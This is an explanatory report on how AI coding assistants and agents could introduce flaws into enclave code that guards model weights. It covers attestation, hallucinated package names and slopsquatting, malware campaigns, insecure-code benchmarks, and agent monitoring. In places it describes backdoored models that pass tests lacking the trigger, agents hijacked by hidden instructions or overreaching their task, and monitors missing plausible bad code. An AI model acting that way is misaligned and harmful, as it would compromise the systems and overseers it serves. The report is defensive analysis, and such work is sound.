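# AI Coding Assistants as a Route for Subverting Security-Critical Code

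## What attestation proves about code, and where AI tools enter

AI coding tools are either assistants, which suggest code for a person to accept, edit or reject, or agents, which edit files, install packages, run commands and submit changes themselves. Some of the leading AI companies now get most of their new code from such tools. Some of the code at any such company protects secrets, and a flaw there matters much more than a flaw in a settings page. An AI tool can introduce such a flaw by mistake, or because somebody has tampered with the tool or with the material it reads.

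The weights of an AI model are a secret of this kind. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, up to a few trillion in the largest models, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can encrypt the weights in storage, but it can't keep them encrypted while the model runs. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The unencrypted weights therefore have to be in some machine's memory, and on an ordinary server whoever controls the machine can read that memory. Cohere's *Security Model*, product documentation from another AI developer, makes this point about companies that rent out servers. It also applies to a lab's own administrators.

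### Enclaves, measurements and keys

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that runs code in memory that the machine's owner and operating system should not be able to read or change. The program that runs inside is called an enclave. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Newer ones can hold an entire virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A virtual machine running in a TEE is also called an enclave.

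Before sending a secret to an enclave, a remote party wants to know what code is loaded there, and memory protection alone does not show this. An enclave's measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into it. A hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from any input. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same one. An attestation is a statement of the enclave's measurement, signed by the hardware, which the remote party checks before trusting the enclave.

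Suppose a lab runs a small enclave, the weight server, that only serves one model. It fetches the encrypted weights from storage, obtains the key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and answers users' requests. Its program file contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them. A separate key service holds the key, and in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the weight server and the key service interact as follows.

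1. The weight server presents an attestation, which contains its measurement and a temporary public key.
2. The key service checks the hardware's signature and checks the measurement against the ones it has approved.
3. If both checks pass, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so that only this enclave can open it.

The measurement *m* is the hash of the code and settings, and *A* is the list of approved measurements. The key service releases the key if and only if the signature is valid and *m* is in *A*, regardless of what the code does.

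Commercial products already work this way. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a system in which the model stays encrypted until attestation passes. Some designs add another party. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that its product uses a separate Intel service to check whether the attestation is authentic. Anthropic is researching the approach too, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, strongly recommends TEEs for models so dangerous that a state might try to steal them, provided that somebody has specified, audited and signed the code inside the TEE in advance.

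### The path of one changed line

Suppose a developer changes one line of the weight server to adjust how many seconds it waits for the key service before trying again. The example is deliberately mundane, but even this change has to go through the whole process.

The first and most obvious place for an AI tool to act is in writing the enclave's source code. The developer may type that code, an assistant may suggest it, or an agent may write it after the developer has asked for something much vaguer, such as fewer failed start-ups. The same is true of the key service's code, which has to validate attestations correctly. If the key service accepts a forged signature, the quality of the weight server doesn't matter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that building a key service is hard and has its own security pitfalls.

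The next step is review, in which a second party reads the change and approves it or sends it back. Reviewers are under strain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could mean that reviewers are catching problems or that there are more problems to catch, and the pattern alone doesn't settle which. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reports the same bottleneck in a team at Google. An obvious remedy is to have an AI tool do some of the reviewing, but then AI may both write and review the same change.

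The weight server also contains a lot of code that the lab didn't write, including a language interpreter, libraries for running neural networks and perhaps a whole operating system. Build tools fetch much of this by name from a package registry, a public store of reusable code such as PyPI for the Python language. Inside the enclave, this code may have the same access to the unencrypted weights as the lab's own. An AI tool asked to "improve the retry logic" may well add another package, even though changing a waiting time doesn't require one, and the lab then depends on code that the tool chose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty base image, drop every dependency they can and audit the rest.

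A compiler then turns the source into a binary, and build scripts pack the binary into the image that the TEE will load. The scripts fix the compiler, its options and the files that go in. An AI tool may write the scripts, and an agent may run them. The running program can differ from the reviewed source, because a compromised build machine can add things that no reviewer saw. If the build is reproducible, anyone with the same source and tools gets exactly the same binary, so others can detect such additions. In a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Luis Merino showed that enclave build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have altered the tools.

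A tool then computes the measurement of the finished image. Because one line has changed, the new measurement is completely different from the old one, and the key service would reject the new weight server. This step involves no judgement about the change, so a longer waiting time and a disastrous bug affect the measurement in the same way.

So someone has to add the new measurement to the approved list. That person sees only a string that means nothing to them, so they have to trust all the earlier steps. An AI tool may prepare the update, and an agent with sufficient permissions could make it. Retired versions with known flaws also have to be removed, because any version still on the list can obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the rules for key release can in effect decrypt the weights, however sound the rules are today.

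After that, the weight server starts, presents its hardware attestation and receives the key. The changed line then runs in the same environment as the unencrypted weights.

### Which code, and whether it is good

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is good. If an image had a flaw when the lab approved it, it will pass attestation every time, because it is still the image the lab approved. The TEE will then protect the flawed program just as it would a sound one. Debugging and tracing, which might otherwise help an administrator notice something odd, do not work inside the TEE.

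Vendors say this openly. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against a host administrator who reads memory, against an attacker who pulls unencrypted weights off a disk, and more broadly against anyone whose power comes from running the infrastructure. It claims none against a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the enclave, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. (Physical attacks and side channels, which infer secrets from things like timing, are also outside its scope.)

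With the weight server in place, the lab no longer has to trust everyone who administers the machines, but it does have to trust the people who write the code, the systems that build it and the people who approve measurements. This is usually an improvement, because a lab can examine code before it runs but can't examine an administrator's conduct in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also expect a well-designed enclave program to need few changes. But the lab benefits only if someone actually examines the code. For enclaves, an insider is any party whose legitimate position lets it change or approve the code, whether or not it intends harm.

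The trusted computing base is everything that must work for the protection to hold. For the weight server, this covers the processor and its firmware (including, on many Intel machines, the TDX module, which Google has reviewed), the enclave's own code, its libraries, the compiler and the key service. Moving from small enclaves to whole virtual machines made TEEs far easier to use, but it also added an operating system to the trusted computing base. By the definition above, an AI coding tool belongs there too unless a competent reviewer would catch a bad line in its output.

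### How much of the code AI writes

AI writes a large share of the code at the leading labs, and that share has grown quickly. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that human developers review it.

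These percentages depend heavily on what one counts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the figure in its text as "more than 80 percent" of production code. When Anthropic's chief executive said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged lines nearer 50%. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as saying that AI writes all of his own code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a popular misreading of a share of code as a share of staff.

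In security-critical code, whether a person directed the work matters more than who typed it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of the same name, finds that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". Human involvement can be slight, since a developer can direct an agent with one sentence and never read the code it writes.

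Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces an index of how much of its AI research and development, not only coding, Claude performs. Claude led about a quarter of that work by August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the share Claude led had been under 1% in February, that Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and that it did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The index rests on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, and Claude did the grading, which is a reason for some caution.

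The same report describes how Anthropic monitors its agents. One monitor checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. Monitors of this kind look for dangerous actions, so they may miss a line of bad code that looks plausible.

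OpenAI's figures measure effort. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, while in June 2026 agents still worked less than people did.

No lab appears to have published the AI-written share of its enclave code. The company-wide figures are a poor substitute because enclave code is a small part of any codebase, may change rarely, and might or might not be held to stricter rules than the rest. Much of what runs in an enclave also comes from outside the lab, where the evidence is thinner. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* summarizes a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. It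 is reasonable to assume that AI tools have touched some of the code in a present-day enclave, but nobody outside the labs can say how much.

### Five cases to keep apart

"The AI put a flaw in the code" can describe quite different events, with different culprits and different remedies. In terms of the weight server:

- Honest error: the tool writes insecure code although nobody has interfered with it, much as a tired programmer might.
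- Invented dependency: the tool calls for a package that does not exist, and an outsider who has registered the invented name supplies the contents.
- Poisoned model: somebody has planted material in the model's training data, and the model's suggestions are less secure as a result.
- Triggered backdoor: the model writes normal code in general and vulnerable code when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in its input.
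- Hijacked or overreaching agent: an agent follows instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, or goes beyond its task without any outsider's help.

Poisoning training data is one way to create a triggered backdoor, so a single attack can fall under both headings. An ordinary sample of a model's code will reveal if its suggestions are consistently worse, but a model with a backdoor can pass every test that omits the trigger.

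## Package names that AI models invent and attackers register

When a coding tool tries to install a package for the weight server, it sometimes gives the name of a package that does not exist. This error is called a package hallucination. On its own it is a nuisance, because the download fails and the developer has to look for the right name. But if someone registers the invented name, the same command succeeds and downloads whatever that person uploaded. Registering a package under a name that AI models tend to invent is called slopsquatting.

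Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or its JavaScript equivalent, npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as the independent researcher Churilov explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model or break into the victim's computer or the systems of the company that runs the model.

### Other ways to plant a package

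In typosquatting, an older attack, someone registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the name is correct, but a badly configured build tool fetches a package that an outsider published on the public registry instead of the company's internal package of the same name. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of this kind in May 2026, with 33 npm packages whose code ran on installation. Both attacks rely on a mistake by a person or a build tool, whereas slopsquatting relies on a mistake by the model.

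Attackers can also publish a real package that does something useful, advertise it well and wait for AI tools to pick it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) documents one such campaign, PromptMink. Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Some of the packages were bait, with working functions for cryptocurrency software and no malicious code of their own, but they depended on other packages that stole secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the attackers replaced it and kept the reputation that the bait packages had built up. In February 2026, a project to build an automated trading agent added one of the bait packages in a code change that lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author.

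PromptMink differs from slopsquatting because every package name existed and the tool reproduced it correctly, so a check for invented names would have found nothing wrong. Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote their documentation for AI agents, and thinks it worked better on agents than on people. The evidence for that comparison is thin, since it consists of two cases in which agents used the packages, with no count of human victims. A co-author label also doesn't show whether the model or the person chose the package.

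### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) provide the usual baseline in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, half taken from Stack Overflow and half written by a language model from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples and 2.23 million package names. The researchers counted a name as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

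Registering an invented name helps an attacker only if a model invents that name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came back all ten times, and for 39% it never came back. The names that came back every time are probably the models' most likely answers rather than products of random sampling. This fits the finding that restricting the models to their most likely words did not reduce the rate of invented names.

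Of these names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Most also weren't misspellings of real names, so an attacker could not have found them by listing likely typing errors. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half differed by six or more.

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, which gave 199,840 responses. The final column counts responses that contain at least one invented name.

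| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Responses affected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini does worst by one measure and best by the other because it refused, or returned no usable code for, almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, falls well within the range of the commercial ones. Churilov didn't test any smaller open models, so they may still behave as they did in 2024.

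The best models' rates, 3.59% in the first study and 3.63% in the second, are weak evidence that models have made no progress in two years, because the studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking each model which packages a program or task required, because explicit install commands appeared in only 7% of outputs. Churilov took names directly from install commands and import statements. With methods this different, a gap of a point or so between the rates would also be weak evidence of a change. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and if they were in the newer models' training data, Churilov's rates are too low.

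The choice of task matters more than the choice of model. In Churilov's data, about 2% to 3% of package mentions were invented names when the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% when a model had written the tasks. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found none in 1,134 Python programs that six models wrote for a standard set of library-heavy exercises. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model can't explain the gap. The exercises mostly call for well-known libraries, and Hillah and colleagues checked only import statements. There were also only 189 different exercises, so finding none is compatible with a true rate of one or two exercises in a hundred. Still, a developer who asks for ordinary work with a mainstream library will probably get invented names at a rate well below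 4%.

### The names that all five models share

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They are attractive targets because whoever registers one can reach customers of four AI companies. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package. Slopsquatting is therefore harder to distinguish from typosquatting among these shared names than among the names that Spracklen and colleagues collected.

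Churilov suggests two reasons why competing companies' models produce the same wrong name. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and every company trains on much the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming convention to a case where it doesn't hold. In either case, if one company retrained its model to stop producing a shared name, other companies' models would still produce it.

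These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, from November 2026. Earlier versions, whose numbers circulated widely, gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names, 53 of them open to registration. Churilov has withdrawn all of those numbers. The old method compared names with package lists from 2025, so it counted packages registered since then as invented. It also counted some correct import statements as errors, because many Python packages have one name for installing and another for importing. Fixing these mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Articles written before the correction still carry the old numbers; Daniel Vaughan (2026), for example, gives 127. There is no new estimate of how many of the 104 names an outsider could register, but at least four are unavailable because an organization owns their part of npm's namespace.

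### Who registers them

Until recently, researchers had published much about how often models invent package names but very little about whether anyone registers them. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names against the live registries about six months after the models had produced them. Someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%.

Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty packages, one of which its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names, and registry records alone don't distinguish them from criminals.

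Churilov meant to show the list of shared names only to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, but accidentally published it on 30 April 2026, and it stayed public until November. This allowed a further test, because attackers watching for such lists should have registered the published names faster than the others. They registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, which is practically the same rate. A stricter comparison, between published names and names that exactly four models had invented, also showed no effect. However, the groups are small, and the study would probably have missed any increase smaller than a jump from 1% to about 10%. The open archive that held the list also recorded only 20 downloads, so the result is reassuring about this list but provides little evidence about a well-publicized one.

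Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names under which malware had once been available. Most people would not call these names invented, since packages once existed under them, and they are not among the 2,282. Spracklen and colleagues had found that deleted packages accounted for a negligible 0.17% of invented names, but even a small share can matter if criminals have already used those names. Churilov calls the 23 names natural targets. That seems right for the ten on PyPI, unless PyPI has blocked them, but less convincing for the 13 on npm. npm has put its own harmless placeholders under those names, and Socket judged a similar placeholder not exploitable.

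### From a rate to a risk

Suppose an AI tool mentions 30 new packages in the course of a project, and each mention has a 4% chance of being an invention. The chance of at least one invented name is

1 − (1 − 0.04)^30 ≈ 0.71, or 71%.

Now suppose that somebody has registered 1% of invented names. Each mention then has a 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 chance of pointing at a registered one, and over the project the chance is

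1 − (1 − 0.0004)^30 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

A project can therefore be very likely to contain a hallucinated package name but very unlikely to contain one that someone has registered. Articles that quote only hallucination rates leave out the second point.

Even 1.2% is not the chance of an attack. If the one confirmed case of malware among the 2,282 names were the only malicious registration, the chance would be about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900. If all 25 registrations were malicious, it would be about 1.3%, or 1 in 77, which is slightly above 1.2% because 25 of 2,282 is a little more than 1%. The true figure is presumably between these two, and an attack also requires somebody to install the package.

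The calculation assumes that the 30 mentions are independent, but they aren't. A model that invents a package name in one file is likely to repeat it in the next, and it will invent far more names for a project in an obscure field than for a routine one. If invented names cluster like this, fewer projects contain them than the calculation predicts, but the affected projects contain more of them.

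A bigger problem is that the 1% covers only names registered after the models produced them. If an attacker had registered a name before April 2026, Churilov's checks would have found an existing package and removed the name from the count. The 1% therefore misses attacks that were already in place, except those that the registries had caught and that appear among the 23. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many such names attackers had already registered.

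A 1.2% risk per project is small for one developer but attractive to an attacker who doesn't care which developer they compromise. Uploading a package is free, and Churilov's whole study, which involved far more querying than an attacker would need, cost about $1,160.

### What has happened so far

In an early test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that several models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. The researchers uploaded an empty package under that name, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. Spracklen and colleagues cite this work as proof that such a package gets real downloads and ends up in other people's projects. Aikido, a security company, describes Alibaba as lucky that Lanyado registered the name before an attacker did. The test showed that the attack was possible,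 but nobody had yet used it to do harm. Lanyado's estimates of the hallucination rate have held up less well, as Spracklen and colleagues measured rates four to six times lower for the same two GPT models.

A package name invented by an AI model can spread when people copy the files that contain it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how this happened with react-codeshift, a name that blends two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name on npm on 14 January 2026. Eriksen traced it to a single code change from October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skill files, instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Other people copied the files, and by January the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories, including in a Japanese translation.

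So a model needed to make this mistake only once for copying to spread it, which rates per mention don't capture. Eriksen's package was harmless, and after the usual burst of automated scans on the first day it got between one and four downloads a day. Eriksen thinks these downloads came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible, because an unused new package normally gets none. But download counts don't identify the downloader, and a few a day is not many for 237 repositories.

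In July 2026 researchers from Tel Aviv University, Technion and the software company Intuit described an attack they call HalluSquatting, according to SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*. Models also invent addresses of code repositories and names of skills. If an attacker holds an invented address, an agent that goes there can pick up hostile instructions (prompt injection). Unlike most prompt injection attacks, this one doesn't need a direct channel to the victim, such as an email. In a demonstration, the researchers got several commercial assistants to run their code. They reported invented names in up to 85% of attempts to copy a repository and up to 100% of attempts to install a skill. These are the worst cases they found, not averages, but they are so far above Churilov's 4% that package figures are a poor guide to what happens when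 agents fetch other kinds of material.

In August 2026, criminals attacked npm with hundreds of packages that delivered the same kind of malware for Windows, macOS and Linux. OpenSourceMalware first reported the attack in *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* and was soon tracking 788 packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 components.

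If AI models did invent these names, this would be by far the biggest case of slopsquatting on record, but the evidence that they did is weak. The headline of OpenSourceMalware's report is confident, but the text is less certain: the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) attributes that wording to Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware. Those are two different explanations, and nobody has published the obvious test of whether models produce these names when given ordinary programming tasks.

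Sonatype's description of the August campaign is evidence against slopsquatting. Its researchers found that the attackers seemed to have automated the naming by combining a few recurring terms with other words, and the researchers don't mention model hallucination. The malware refers to Russian banks and payment firms, so the names could equally imitate a payment company's internal packages, although that is also conjecture. The names' plausibility doesn't help identify their origin, because Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* examined 4,309 malicious packages and found that attackers generally choose names that would look natural in real development work. On present evidence, the August campaign was mass-produced malware with automatically generated names, and calling it slopsquatting is premature.

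Researchers have shown repeatedly that the attack would work, and Churilov found one invented name that later carried malware. None of these reports documents a company that was breached because a model invented a package name that an attacker had registered. Such a breach would be hard to recognize afterwards, since an installed package looks the same whether its name came from a model, a tutorial or a typing error.

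### Remedies aimed at invented names

The simplest remedy is to look up every package name in the registry. This is more useful when code enters the repository than at installation, because developers can remove a wrong name before anyone registers it. A lookup at installation achieves almost nothing, since an unregistered name would have failed to install anyway and a name that an attacker has registered passes the check. Among the unpublished names in Churilov's study that somebody later registered, the median delay was 89 days, which leaves reasonable time to catch them. A lookup would also have caught react-codeshift in October 2025, three months before Eriksen claimed it.

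Another approach is to make models invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tried three methods on two small open models. Retrieval adds descriptions of relevant real packages to the prompt. In self-checking, the model labels each package it suggested as real or invented, and tries again if it labels any as invented. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples from which the researchers had removed the invented names.

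| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, % invented | CodeLlama 7B, % invented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| Retrieval | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| Self-checking | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| All three | 2.40 | 9.32 |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names by far the most, but it also made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, so it solved only about half as many problems. CodeLlama's score fell less, from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to accept any name as valid. The same percentages may not apply to the large models of 2026, which start from a much lower rate of invented names. Churilov also points to a weakness in newer training methods that use the registry to decide which names are real. An attacker who registers an invented name early enough can get it labelled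 as real.

Detectors are meant to catch invented names that somebody has already registered. Hillah and colleagues combined a registry lookup with signs of a dubious package, such as a recent registration date and no named author. They ran it on the 1,134 ordinary programs and on 600 more from prompts that deliberately asked for obscure or imaginary libraries. The lookup found 88% of the missing packages, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the correct answers also came from a registry lookup. The other signs raised ten more alarms, all about two packages that did exist. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious, and their detector gives a probability of about 30%. That is high enough to justify having a person check the package, but not to block a build automatically.

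Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a similar detector into a tool that makes a small open model try again whenever a name looks wrong, and passes the task to a larger model if that fails. Of 300 prompts, many designed to provoke invented names, 76% ended with no suspicious names. The larger model belonged to the same family as the small one, and about 84% of the small model's failures recurred there, so a fallback model from the same family appears to help little.

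Raj and Sahu also report that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as squats or poor imitations. This is not a fair measure of slopsquatting, because 36 of those 90 alarms concern one name that programmers correctly use to import a well-known image library, and several of the others are of the same type. Churilov's method would not count these as hallucinations if they appeared only in import statements. Confusing module names with package names is still somewhat dangerous, because a developer or agent that sees a missing-module error may try to install a package under the module's name and get somebody else's package.

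The registries can also refuse names. When Churilov disclosed the earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team replied that its existing rules already blocked registration of all but 41 of the Python names.

Spracklen and colleagues call a list of known good packages blunt because somebody has to keep it up to date. This is a real problem in general programming, where developers constantly need new packages and will get annoyed with a list that is always behind and bypass it. It matters much less for a program that rarely changes.

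### The enclave build and the developer's machine

The weight server is such a program. A lab that follows the advice to drop every dependency it can, and fixes the exact version of the rest, gives an AI tool few chances to add a name. Suppose tools propose two new packages in a year. With the same 4% and 1% as before, the chance of at least one invented name is about 8%, and the chance of one that is also registered is about 0.08%, before any human review. Each proposal should also appear as a new line in a short list, where it is much easier to question than one import among thousands. The result from Hillah and colleagues suggests that 4% is probably too high for code that uses a few well-known libraries.

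The protection is weaker when the enclave is a whole virtual machine that contains Python and a set of neural-network libraries. Those libraries depend on other packages that the lab didn't choose, and any of those packages' authors may have used an AI tool. Pinning the package versions prevents unexpected changes, but it also preserves any bad package already present.

If a malicious package got into the image, the TEE would not help, since an approved image passes attestation whatever it contains. According to OpenSourceMalware, the packages from August run when a program first loads them, so a ban on installation scripts would not have stopped them, and such code could start inside the enclave. It would probably achieve little there. The malware in these campaigns downloads further programs from the internet and searches for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An enclave with no open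 route to the internet would block the downloads, and the attackers were not looking for weights. An attacker who wanted the weights would have to write more specific malware and get a model to suggest it to the right people, but slopsquatting gives an attacker almost no control over who the victim is.

Attackers are more likely to compromise a developer's own machine than the enclave build. Developers and their agents install packages all the time to try an idea, run a test or get past an error, and most of these packages are never added to the enclave's list of dependencies. The example with 30 new packages is a reasonable picture of this activity, but not of the enclave build. A single installation can be enough to compromise the machine, even if the developer deletes the package five minutes later. The PromptMink malware collected configuration files that often hold passwords, and later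 versions copied entire projects and added a key that let the attackers log in again. After the August campaign, Sonatype advised checking developers' workstations and build machines, and treating any that had installed the packages as compromised.

An attacker who has stolen a developer's login can propose changes to the weight server's code under that developer's name, and the changes will look like normal work. If the developer is one of the few who may edit the list of approved measurements, the attacker may also be able to approve an image. The enclave's short list of dependencies does not prevent this, because the invented package was never on it. A lab can reduce the risk by letting agents install packages only in a disposable environment that holds no credentials.

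## Insecure code that assistants suggest without any attacker

An AI coding assistant can get every package name right and still write code that an attacker can exploit, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Models learn from public code, which contains many insecure examples, and insecure code usually works as well as secure code until somebody attacks it.

People often merge the claim that models emit vulnerable code with the claim that people who work with models ship more vulnerable code than they would have written alone. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) explains why the difference matters. A researcher can test the first claim just by prompting a model and grading the output. The second claim is a comparison, so testing it takes real programmers and a control group that works without the model.

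A model that often suggests insecure code does not necessarily make finished software less secure. People edit and reject suggestions, so some of the model's flaws never reach the finished program. People also write flawed code without any help. A model that gets 40% of security-sensitive tasks wrong is a danger to programmers who get 20% wrong, but an improvement for those who get 60% wrong. A fairly safe model could also make software worse if its users stopped checking.

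### Grading what models write

In 2022 Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of the suggestions that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, made for a fixed set of prompts, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) finds a similar rate, with a known type of vulnerability in roughly 44% of tasks.

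Veracode sells code-scanning software, so it benefits from alarming results, but its method is clear. It wrote 80 tasks, each a single function with part of the body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. Each function has at least one secure and one insecure completion, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then checked the completed code with its own static analyser, a program that looks for vulnerable patterns in code without running it.

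The tasks cover only four weaknesses, with 20 tasks for each, and the overall figure depends heavily on which weaknesses were chosen. Across all the models Veracode has tested, 87% of answers used a sound cryptographic algorithm, and 83% avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Only 15% avoided cross-site scripting, in which the input becomes part of a web page, and 12% avoided log injection, in which the input is used to forge log entries. Veracode also picked weaknesses that its analyser detects accurately, which is sensible but leaves out most of the mistakes that matter in an enclave.

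*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (2026), by the security consultancy IOActive, is much broader. It tested 27 models and coding tools on 730 prompts, producing nearly 20,000 samples in 27 programming languages. The prompts again did not mention security, and 72 automated detectors checked the samples for 219 categories of vulnerability. The average score was 59%, and IOActive rated 31.6% of the samples fully exploitable. Because that rating comes from detectors, it is weaker evidence than an attack someone has carried out.

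The vendors' results differ on cryptography, which was the best category in Veracode's tests and one of the consistent failures in IOActive's. This is probably because Veracode tests only the choice of algorithm, and code can use a good algorithm incorrectly. IOActive's worst results were for infrastructure code, such as the files that describe how to build a software image, where 70% to 97% of samples were vulnerable. The scripts that build the weight server's image are infrastructure code.

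Leaving security out of the prompt is realistic, though it may seem unfair. Mousavi and colleagues told 44 professional developers that their code would be assessed for security, but only two deliberately raised the subject with Copilot.

### Attacking the code instead

Static analysers raise false alarms and miss real flaws. The alternative is to run the program and attack it, as the academic benchmark BaxBench does with 28 kinds of web application. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, but a program that withstands every attack may still have one that nobody thought to test, so the benchmark gives an upper bound on security.

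The bound is loose. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new attacks for the same 28 applications and ran them on the same AI-written programs. With the new attacks, more than twice as many programs counted as insecure. The researchers checked all 71 attacks by hand. Apart from a class of resource-exhaustion attacks, which they left out of their main results, they found one that was unsound.

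They then built a second benchmark, AutoBaxBench, with 40 new applications. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on both. It produced working programs at similar rates on BaxBench (81%) and AutoBaxBench (83%), but the share of programs that both worked and resisted every attack fell from 60% to 36%. Attacks therefore succeeded against about a quarter of its working programs on BaxBench and more than half on AutoBaxBench.

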